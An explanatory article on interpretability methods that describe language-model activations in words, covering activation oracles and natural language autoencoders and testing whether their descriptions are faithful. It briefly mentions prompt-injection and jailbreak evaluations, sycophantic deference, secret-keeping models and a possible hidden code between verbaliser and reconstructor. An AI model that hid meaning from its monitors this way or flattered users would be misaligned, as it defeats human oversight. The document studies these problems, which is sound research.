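This vector is closest to B, so the network outputs B first. It then receives B as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves (0.09, 0). This remainder points towards A. Subtracting 0.1 × A leaves (−0.01, 0), which points towards C. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

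A linear probe can't read the second token without first peeling off the first. In two-token sequences, C, A gives (−0.9, 0), which lies on a straight line between (−1.1, 0) for C, C and (0.9, 0) for A, C. Both of those sequences have C as their second token, so no linear threshold can pick out the sequences whose second token is A.

Csordás and colleagues compared three hypotheses by editing the stored vector and checking whether the network repeated the intended sequence. To test the first, they replaced a subspace for each position, and to test the second, a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. To test the third, they added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. The table shows the share of successful edits by the number of dimensions in the network's memory.

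| Hypothesis | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled token vectors | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

All the networks repeat at least 95% of sequences correctly, so the zeros don't reflect a failure to learn the task. In the 64-dimensional network, both a linear probe and a small nonlinear one failed to recover the sequence when they had to predict all the tokens at once. A probe designed to decode and remove one token at a time was almost perfect. The last row is weaker evidence on its own, because edits with scaled vectors also work in large networks that clearly have a separate subspace for each position.

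The network plausibly uses the magnitude code because 64 dimensions are too few to give each of the 270 combinations of nine positions and 30 tokens its own perpendicular direction. With the magnitude code, the network has to distinguish only 30 token vectors. But the code suits only tasks in which the network reads the tokens back in a fixed order.

Lee and colleagues list this result as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis. They also list circular features, which challenge only one-dimensionality. The GRU's memory is approximately a weighted sum of token vectors, and adding a vector changes one token without changing the others. Additivity and linear control therefore hold, but linear accessibility fails, as in the earlier example h = z₁ + 2z₂.

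Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn a magnitude code too, but they did not test this. The rescaling before each layer would not prevent it, because dividing the whole vector by its length preserves the ratios between its parts. But transformers have less need for the code, because attention gives them access to earlier tokens without packing them all into one vector. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It proposes, as a working hypothesis for transformers with one common type of rescaling, that an activation's magnitude carries information about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. This would be one extra quantity stored in the magnitude, not a sequence of tokens stored at different scales.

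## How do methods that describe activations in words work?

A nonlinear probe can detect features that don't lie along a single direction, but the researcher still has to choose the feature in advance and supply labelled examples. A verbaliser is a language model that takes an activation as input and outputs text about it, so it can mention features that nobody thought to look for. All verbalisers receive the activation in much the same way, but they differ in whether and how researchers train them to read it.

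### Inserting an activation where a word would go

After looking up the token embeddings, a transformer only does arithmetic on vectors, so it can process any vector of the right length, even one that doesn't belong to a token. To read an activation, the researcher writes a prompt such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message" and replaces the vector for the placeholder [X] with the activation. The model then continues the prompt as usual, and its attention heads can copy information from the activation as they would from a word.

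*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) shows that some older methods are special cases of this step. The researcher can choose the prompt, the model that reads the activation and the layer where it is inserted, and can transform the activation before inserting it. The logit lens inserts the activation unchanged at the last layer, and the tuned lens transforms it before inserting it there.

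The layer at which an activation is inserted determines how nonlinear the readout is. At the last layer, the readout is linear apart from rescaling. An activation inserted near the first layer passes through dozens of layers, which can multiply its coordinates together or respond only when some combination of them exceeds a threshold. One layer of neurons was enough to read the feature "the signs agree", for which the difference of means is zero. A verbaliser has many such layers, so it could describe this feature, but whether it does depends on its weights.

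The extra layers also make the output harder to trace. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that one can't tell which part of an activation led a verbaliser to a particular statement. The later layers may also add knowledge. If an activation identifies France and the prompt asks for the capital, "Paris" may come from the reading model's weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the remaining computation can decode the information, not that the activation stores all of it. But the new prompt excludes the original text, so any details specific to that text must have come through the activation or be a guess.

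Another difficulty is that an activation from a middle layer doesn't resemble the vectors that early layers normally receive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the inserted vector much longer than a typical token embedding. They suspect this helps because the early layers' updates are too small to change its direction much before it reaches layers that can use it. For example, adding an update of length 1 at right angles turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 50 by only about 1 degree.

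### Reading without training

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model to interpret its own activations without further training. They inserted each activation at layer 3, in place of five copies of a placeholder, and started the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

A language model tends to keep writing after it has used up what the activation contains. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may represent only Mount Everest. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word by how much the activation raises its probability:

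relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words).

Suppose "Mount" has a probability of 0.6 with the activation and 0.001 without it, while "attraction" has 0.80 and 0.75. The scores are the differences, about 0.6 and 0.05, so "attraction" was probably predicted from the earlier words. But a low score doesn't prove that the activation lacks the information, because the activation may hold a fact that the earlier words also make easy to guess.

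To test the method, Chen and colleagues generated scenes from text-based games, took the activation at an object's last mention, and had the model choose between a true and a false description of the object's state. It was right about 60–80% of the time, and did better with activations from later layers. This roughly matched a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples. Chen and colleagues also retrained the model by rewarding it when the method's descriptions contained nothing harmful, and report that this cut the success rate of a prompt-injection attack by 85%.

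*Patchscopes* uses different prompts for different questions. One prompt, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", encourages the model to name whatever replaces the question mark. From layer 10 onwards, using a prompt of this kind predicted the next token better than the logit lens or tuned lens in all four models tested. Other prompts ask for an attribute, such as the capital of a country. Across 12 such tasks, this method did significantly better than trained probes on six and about as well on five. With a prompt that asks for a description, Ghandeharioun and colleagues followed the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers. The output named Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

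The model that describes an activation can also be different from the one that produced it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues got better descriptions of activations from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna when they used the 13-billion-parameter version to generate them, after fitting a map between the two models' activation spaces.

The main weakness of these methods, as Barez and colleagues explain, is that a standard language model has never learned to read inserted activations. The unfamiliar input can distort the output or cause the model to miss important information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that untrained copies of their models produced nonsense when given an activation as a token embedding. Chen and colleagues got better results, perhaps partly because they inserted activations at layer 3 and used a different model.

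### Training on questions and answers

Training a verbaliser requires activations paired with correct descriptions, and nobody has a collection of such pairs. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) creates approximate pairs by controlling the target model's prompt. For example, the prompt might instruct the model to evoke a sense of triumphant hubris in its next reply. Another language model then writes a question about how the assistant responds, with an answer that mentions self-assured victory. The decoder, a copy of the target model, learns to give that answer from the target model's layer 15 activations. The dataset has 16,732 such items.

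In some examples, the decoder receives activations only from the user's message, not from the instruction before it, so it must find traces of the instruction that attention has carried forward. The answers describe the instruction rather than anything measured in the activations, so they are wrong if the target model ignored the instruction. The 2026 conference version of *LatentQA* therefore calls the answers pseudo-labels. It reports that the decoder did better than probes at uncovering hidden system prompts and extracting facts about relations.

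Pan and colleagues also use the decoder to steer the target model. They choose a question and a desired answer, then use the gradient of the decoder's error to find how the target model's activations must change for the decoder to give that answer. This method needs no contrasting prompts, and the change can differ between activations.

An activation oracle is a verbaliser trained in this way on a broader set of tasks, so that it can answer arbitrary questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained one for each of four models. For the three open models, they used about a million examples:

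| Task | Examples | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the tokens before or after the activations | 600,000 | The original text |
| Answer yes/no questions, for example about sentiment, tense or truth | 336,000 | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Answer questions about an instruction | 64,000 | The instructions in Pan and colleagues' data |

The token-prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples. The oracle receives one or more consecutive activations and must predict up to a few dozen tokens from the text either before or after them. These tokens never overlap with the ones the activations came from.

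Karvonen and colleagues tested whether variety in the training data helps, or only quantity, by comparing two training sets of 400,000 examples for Qwen3 8B. The set with 60% token-prediction examples gave better results on most tests than the set with none, and the full set of one million examples gave the best results. But token prediction also rewards the oracle for recovering text, which may encourage text inversion, where a verbaliser reconstructs the input and answers from that. Partly to limit this, most of the yes/no examples include only one activation.

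Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to the placeholder's vector instead of replacing it. If **h** is the placeholder's vector after the second layer and **v** is the activation, the new vector is

**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| **v** / |**v**|,

where |**h**| is the length of **h**. For example, if **h** = (3, 4) and **v** = (0, 20), then **v** is rescaled to length 5 and **h**′ = (3, 9). When they used replacement instead, the vectors at the placeholder positions grew 100,000-fold during training by the time they reached the insertion point.

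Matching the lengths lets one oracle read activations from several layers, as well as differences between activations, without adjustment. It preserves the ratios between different parts of the vector but discards the vector's length, so **v** and 2**v** give exactly the same input. If a model represents the intensity of a feature by the length of the whole vector, an oracle that receives a single activation can't recover that intensity.

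### Passing the activation through a list of concepts

An activation oracle gives an answer without showing what it relied on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by placing a sparse layer between the activation and the language model. For an activation **a**, the decoder receives

**a**′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc **a** + **b**).

The encoder uses the matrix W_enc to take the dot product of the activation with each of 32,768 learned directions, called concepts. It adds a constant to each score, then applies TopK, which keeps the 16 highest and sets the rest to zero. W_emb turns the remaining scores back into a vector, which goes into the decoder as a token embedding would. The decoder has no access to the original activation. Because the encoder runs without the question as input, it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

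Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder on web text, using Llama 3.1 8B as the target model. They divided each passage into three stretches of 16 tokens. The target model read the first two, the encoder compressed the activations from the middle stretch, and the decoder predicted the last stretch from the compressed version. This training favors concepts that help predict the following text. Nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in a run of 72 million tokens, until the researchers added a loss term that moved unused directions slightly towards current activations. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model had assumed about its user.

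The method can detect features that a single linear probe can't read, even though its encoder resembles a sparse autoencoder's. Suppose the encoder has the four concepts (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and keeps only the one with the highest score. Each of the four activations in the "signs agree" example scores highest on a different concept, and the decoder can learn that the first two concepts mean "yes". This works only if the learned directions cover the relevant cases, as the ten directions did for the character-counting curve.

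Researchers can inspect the active concepts behind an answer by reading a description of each one. A separate automated system generates these descriptions from the passages where each concept is strongest. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a description that included legal contexts. But the same description also covered full stops and references to future events, so it is fairly weak evidence that legal liability was a concern.

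Another case has better support. Llama often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. Dates and times appeared in the decoder's output for about 30% of such comparisons, and date-related concepts were among the strongest in more than 90% of them. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

Compressing the activation can make the decoder less accurate. On questions about users, the method roughly matched a decoder without the sparse layer after training on 36 million tokens. But on one complicated jailbreak, removing the sparse layer at test time more than tripled how often the decoder recognised the harmful request, even though the decoder had not trained without that layer. Replacing the encoder with one from a separately trained sparse autoencoder worked poorly, so the decoder depends on concepts learned jointly with it.

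### Natural language autoencoders

A question can suggest its own answer, and researchers may not know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead produces a description without a question, and trains on the activations themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones. An NLA has two parts:

- The verbaliser, AV, is a copy of the target model. It receives an activation h in place of a token embedding and writes a description z.
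- The reconstructor, AR, is a copy of the target model up to the layer that h came from. It reads z without seeing h. A learned linear map and constant convert its activation at the last token into an estimate of h.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where E is the average over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions that the verbaliser samples for them. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so an NLA also loses the activation's length.

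They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with that of always guessing the mean activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖².

For example, if guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as its input and the original activation as its target. The verbaliser can't learn this way because it outputs words, and gradients can't pass through the choice of words. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a lower reconstruction error. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. If four descriptions give errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, the average is 0.30, so training reinforces the first two and discourages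 the last. Both parts update at every step, each with the other held fixed.

This loss doesn't require the description to be readable. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and ask it to summarise the main features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

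The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting point. To check whether the descriptions relied on a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly.

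Because of the warm start, the descriptions also begin as another model's guesses about what the target model is processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The descriptions keep the summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings throughout training.

A higher FVE did not always make the descriptions much more informative. On one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning. FVE also gives the most weight to whatever varies most between activations, which may not be what most affects the model's behaviour. Because the reconstructor is a copy of the target model, a description with some false claims can still score well by putting the copy in a similar state.

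To see whether NLA training teaches a more general skill, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalisers from different stages of training and trained them as activation oracles on Pan and colleagues' questions. All did better than a model trained on the questions alone. But further reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and training instead on the simpler task of reproducing the preceding tokens often worked about as well and took less computing power.

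Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, called cycle-consistent activation oracles. It also uses a verbaliser and a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023.

### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

Because an NLA can turn text back into activations, researchers can edit a description and test the effect on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". They followed the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line:

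1. The verbaliser described the activation as part of a humorous verse, probably about a rabbit. It also made up quotations that were not in the prompt.
2. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description.
3. The reconstructor converted the original and edited descriptions into two activations, h_orig and h_edit.
4. The researchers subtracted one from the other to get Δ = h_edit − h_orig.
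5. They added this vector to the real activation at the line break, at the layer the NLA was trained on: h ← h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

When the steering strength α was 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

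A nonlinear reader and a nonlinear writer have thus produced an ordinary steering vector. The reconstructor's design shows why it resembles activation addition, the method that subtracts the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Write the reconstructor's output as Wg(z) + b, where g(z) is its activation at the last token of the description, and W and b are the learned matrix and constant. Then

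Δ = W (g(z_edit) − g(z_orig)).

The constant cancels, leaving the difference between the activations for two texts, multiplied by a matrix. Any reconstruction error that both texts share also cancels. This may be why steering worked better in Opus 4.6 than replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. Replacement had no effect on the rhyme in that model. In Claude Haiku 3.5, replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA used the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning mechanism.

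The vector depends on the rest of the description, so the same edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" could give a different direction in another context. At α = 0.5, the vector is half as long as the activation, which is too large for its effect to be just the approximately linear response that almost any network shows to a small change. The experiment is weak evidence that the verbaliser decoded a plan from the activation, because the edited text contains the word "mouse" and the vector may simply make that word more likely.

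Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this objection with an edit that doesn't mention the output. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. The researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of the tag containing the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" in them, and averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions. Adding the average vector made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. But random vectors are a weak baseline, and the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not recur through Claude's public interface.

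### The cost of a description

A linear probe computes one dot product per activation, which takes a few thousand multiplications. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and each token requires a pass through a model as large as the target. For a model with 27 billion parameters, one description takes roughly 13 trillion multiplications, more than a billion times as many as the probe needs. Describing every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens.

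| Verbaliser | Target model | Reported training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Qwen3 8B | 10 GPU-hours |
| Activation oracle | Llama 3.3 70B | 90 GPU-hours |
| NLA, reinforcement learning only | Gemma 3 27B | About 580 GPU-hours |

The Gemma run raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 processors. Oracles also take less compute to run, because they can give short answers and take many activations at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, or on every token a model produces during large-scale reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore have to choose which activations in a long transcript to describe.

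## Does a description report what the activation holds?

A verbaliser passes an activation through many nonlinear layers, so it can detect features that a linear probe misses, but it can also work out things that the activation doesn't contain. For example, we might want to know whether an activation that stores the number 221 also records that 221 isn't prime. A linear probe that separated primes from other numbers would be good evidence that it does. A correct answer from a verbaliser is weaker evidence, because the verbaliser can compute more than the probe and may have recovered only the number 221 and found the factors 13 and 17 itself.

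### What a strong reader can do by itself

Researchers can measure whether a probe reports what the activation holds by fitting a second probe to random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this for probes that predict parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task gives every word one fixed random label, so that "cat" might always be type 12 and "run" type 3. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

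Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A small probe that scores 96% on the real task and 65% on the control task has a selectivity of 31 points. A large probe that scores 97% and 92% has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and found that nonlinear probes were about as accurate as linear ones but much less selective.

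Interventions don't solve the problem if the method that reads the activations is unrestricted. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers can fit a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. They replace one variable's value with its value from another run, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be any nonlinear function, almost any network can pass this test for almost any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input, and a flexible enough map can compute whatever the algorithm needs from that. In one experiment, such maps got perfect scores on language models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task.

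A verbaliser is more restricted than this because it must read every activation with the same weights, and researchers often ask it questions that its training did not cover, so it can't have memorised the answers. But it starts with a language model's knowledge of the world, so if an activation identifies its input text, the verbaliser can potentially answer any question it could answer from that text.

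The natural control is therefore a language model that reads the text and has no activations. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, shows when this control sets an upper limit. For any fact that the transcript settles,

information in the description ≤ information in the activation ≤ information in the transcript,

because the model computes the activation from the transcript, and the verbaliser computes the description from the activation. The second inequality can fail for facts about the model itself, such as a hidden habit from fine-tuning. Activations also depend on the model's weights, which someone who reads only the transcript doesn't know. Verbalisers are most useful for facts of this kind, which are also the hardest to check.

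### Text inversion and the reader's own knowledge

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a common benchmark can be answered without access to the activations. A typical item mentions a country and asks for its currency. The paper compares three ways for Llama 3.1 8B to answer. In the first, Pan and colleagues' decoder reads the activations. In the second, an ordinary copy of Llama reads the original text. In the third, a separate model rebuilds the text from the activations, and the ordinary copy reads only the rebuilt text. The table shows the share of correct answers for each.

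| Question | Decoder, from activations | Original text | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The decoder clearly outperformed the original text only on the two questions about athletes, and its extra training could explain that. The rebuilt text worked as well as the original, so these activations contain enough of the text for a verbaliser to answer by text inversion. A good score on this benchmark therefore can't rule out that the decoder works this way, though the experiment doesn't show that it does.

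In a further test, Li and colleagues used pairs of models that had learned different facts. When the verbaliser had learned something that the target model had not, it tended to answer from its own knowledge. Most verbalisers are copies of the target model, which hides this error. Both models have learned the same facts, so the answer is right whether it comes from the activation or from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

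Denamganaï's experiments measure how much detail a description preserves. Denamganaï ran 96 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection through Qwen2.5 7B to obtain activations. A language model wrote several short true accounts of each conversation. For each account, it also wrote up to eight false versions with one claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", and a separate set of up to eight with two claims changed. Another language model then had to pick out the true account, using either the transcript or an NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation.

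The false versions can be recognizable as false without relevant evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from the wrong conversation. The true account ranked above 56.3% of the false ones with the wrong description and 61.5% with the right one, so the right description closed (61.5 − 56.3) / (100 − 56.3) = 12% of the gap to a perfect score. For Gemma 3 12B, it closed about 25%. The transcript closed 92–100% of the gap, an activation oracle's answers 19%, and the logit lens at most 7%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which of several conversations an account came from. In that test, the true account ranked above 86% of the alternatives.

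The transcript was certain to score highest, because it determines which accounts are true, and a model that had read it screened the false ones. The verbalisers may also have scored low because a single activation doesn't contain such fine detail. A linear probe on the same activations closed only 17% of the gap. In addition, the oracle received only the request "Describe this text", which was not one of its training questions. The low scores therefore show that one description is a poor substitute for the transcript, but they don't show that it misreports the activation.

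In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3 8B to identify an essay writer's native language, the period in which a book was written, and the age of a blog's author. For almost all of 32 wordings of these questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This improvement would be unexpected if the verbaliser had only recovered the text. But the text did contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. The verbaliser may have learned to draw such inferences itself by training on a stronger model's summaries. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than a transcript-only baseline at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

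One remedy is to train verbalisers on questions that text inversion can't answer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model split the target model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) into two parts and write a question about the second. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but possibly answerable from its activations. Replacing Pan and colleagues' questions with these raised the oracle's score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Other changes, such as reading several layers at once, raised it to 0.435.

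Some reported failures of oracles come from how researchers score them. In earlier tests, oracles were near chance at detecting when a model had deferred to its user. Bauer and colleagues found that the oracle answers "No" to almost everything, so its accuracy on such a task was 0.50. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and its AUROC was 0.83. The number of activations the oracle receives also matters. When asked why Qwen3 8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen itself scored below 2.10, even with the full text.

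### How often do verbalisers invent details?

Descriptions also contain false claims about the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to extract checkable claims from NLA descriptions and compare them with the source. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description correctly identified the topic but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. In general, claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text. The researchers therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes.

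Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which might have lowered the rate, but the difference was noisy. False claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones. For example, if a passage is about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king of that dynasty may still move the reconstruction towards the right region of activation space.

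An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï describes, shows that training for reconstruction only weakly encourages true descriptions. They trained one NLA in the usual way and another that started out writing implausible descriptions. The two reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The corresponding rate stayed flat in the Claude models, but both the models and the method of judging claims were different.

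Activation oracles can be harder to check than NLAs because an oracle may invent an answer based on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle why a model had answered a request about bypassing electronic locks the way it did. The oracle replied with an unrelated story about making a brand name memorable. Simple rewordings of a question also changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%.

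Researchers have tried several ways to reduce or filter out false claims. The easiest is to look for repetition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text, and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier ones. Consensus sampling applies the same idea to repeated answers about the same activations. Bauer and colleagues tested it on models that had learned to keep a word secret. The oracle named the word correctly 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Filtering by agreement removes unstable guesses but not consistent biases, such as the oracle's tendency to answer "No".

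A second approach is to reward accuracy during training. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model score each description from 1 to 9 against the text and several continuations sampled from the target model. After 500 training steps without this score, they added it to the reconstruction reward for a final 50 steps. The share of true claims rose substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected by steering.

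Penalizing false claims throughout training instead made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA added false links to Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event, "likely university setting". In both versions, the judge ignored claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's internal state. The method therefore makes descriptions of the text more accurate but may not improve claims about the internal state.

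Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took a third approach in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They trained one model to rebuild the source text from an activation, without giving it any question. A second model answers questions using only the rebuilt text, so a researcher can see what the answer relied on. To improve the first model, they sampled eight reconstructions of each text, scored each on whether it supported correct answers and preserved names and numbers, and trained the model to prefer the better ones. For activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this preference training raised the overall score from 0.458 to 0.608. The best verbaliser that answers questions directly scored 0.492. Training on the better reconstructions alone, without contrasting them with worse ones, barely helped.

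The effect on invented details was different. The table shows results on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text not in the training data.

| Result | Three direct question-answering verbalisers | Two-stage method before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a patient's name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% |
| Gave the correct name | 1–9% | 0% | 3% |
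| Age correct within two years | 32–39% | 49% | 27% |
| Sex correct | 99–100% | 96% | 70% |
| Recovered the key clinical finding | 1–4% | 11% | 12% |

The two-stage method invented far fewer names even before preference training, which slightly increased the number. This is probably because a direct question about the patient's name pushes a verbaliser to supply one, whereas a reconstruction can leave it out. After preference training, the method identified the patient's sex no more accurately than a model with no information about the patient, and the share of highly repetitive reconstructions on the main test rose from under 1% to 28%. Zhao and colleagues explicitly use text inversion instead of avoiding it, so their method is better suited to showing what text an activation preserves than what the model has concluded from that text.

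### Could the descriptions contain a hidden code?

A private code between an NLA's verbaliser and reconstructor need not look garbled. It could read as ordinary English in which words don't have their usual meanings. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect this. Suppose the verbaliser exchanged "French" and "German" in every description, and the reconstructor exchanged them back before reading. If σ stands for the exchange, the result is

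AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h)),

so the FVE is exactly the same, but a person who reads the description will believe the wrong language every time. The proof shows that such a code is possible, not that training produces one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing, shuffling or translating descriptions lowered FVE slightly, and that the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting the descriptions to remove contradictions, or condensing them to two or three sentences, lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove information. The tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but they could miss a code that swaps whole concepts. If the pair used every expression for French to mean German, then "the language of Paris" and "français" would both mean German, and paraphrase or translation would preserve the error. Comparing a description with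 the source text would expose such a swap in claims about the text, but there is no similar check for claims about the model's intentions.

Another test replaces the reconstructor with one that never trained with the verbaliser. Denamganaï used Gemma's reconstructor to compare Qwen's descriptions with the true and false accounts, then tested Gemma's descriptions with Qwen's reconstructor. The outside reconstructor separated true from false accounts about as well as Qwen's own, but closed 12 percentage points less of the gap than Gemma's own. This suggests that Gemma's verbaliser and reconstructor share some private conventions, but the order reversed when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, and the reason is unclear. Either way, both NLAs were poor at separating true from false accounts, so private conventions can't be the main cause.

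A description can also help the reconstructor by quoting the text, which is readable but uninformative. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that receives the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its descriptions contained 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, while this NLA reached about 0.8. Quotation alone could therefore account for much of its score. Its results on the other tests were not noticeably worse, except on one test early in training.

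### Does reconstruction show that a description explains anything?

Suppose a description uses words in their ordinary sense and gets everything about the text right. It may still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score can't detect this error. Their argument has five steps:

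1. A description explains an activation only if it correctly states the activation's role in producing the output.
2. The reconstruction score measures only the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.
3. To make that distance small, a description has to identify the activation, but doesn't have to say what the activation does.
4. A false statement about its role can therefore score as well as a true one, provided that both lead the reconstructor to the same place.
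5. A good score is therefore evidence that the description identifies the activation, but not that it explains it.

In one example, a description says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that it changed the rebuilt vector.

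The loss function supports this argument because it contains the activation and its reconstruction but nothing from the target model's later layers. Two models with identical activations at one layer could use them differently in later layers, and the same descriptions would get the same scores for both. The fourth step is less certain in practice. A network that is deciding to soften bad news may have a different activation from one that is merely processing an apology. If so, a false account of the decision could lower the score. The deletion experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because it covered only claims about the text.

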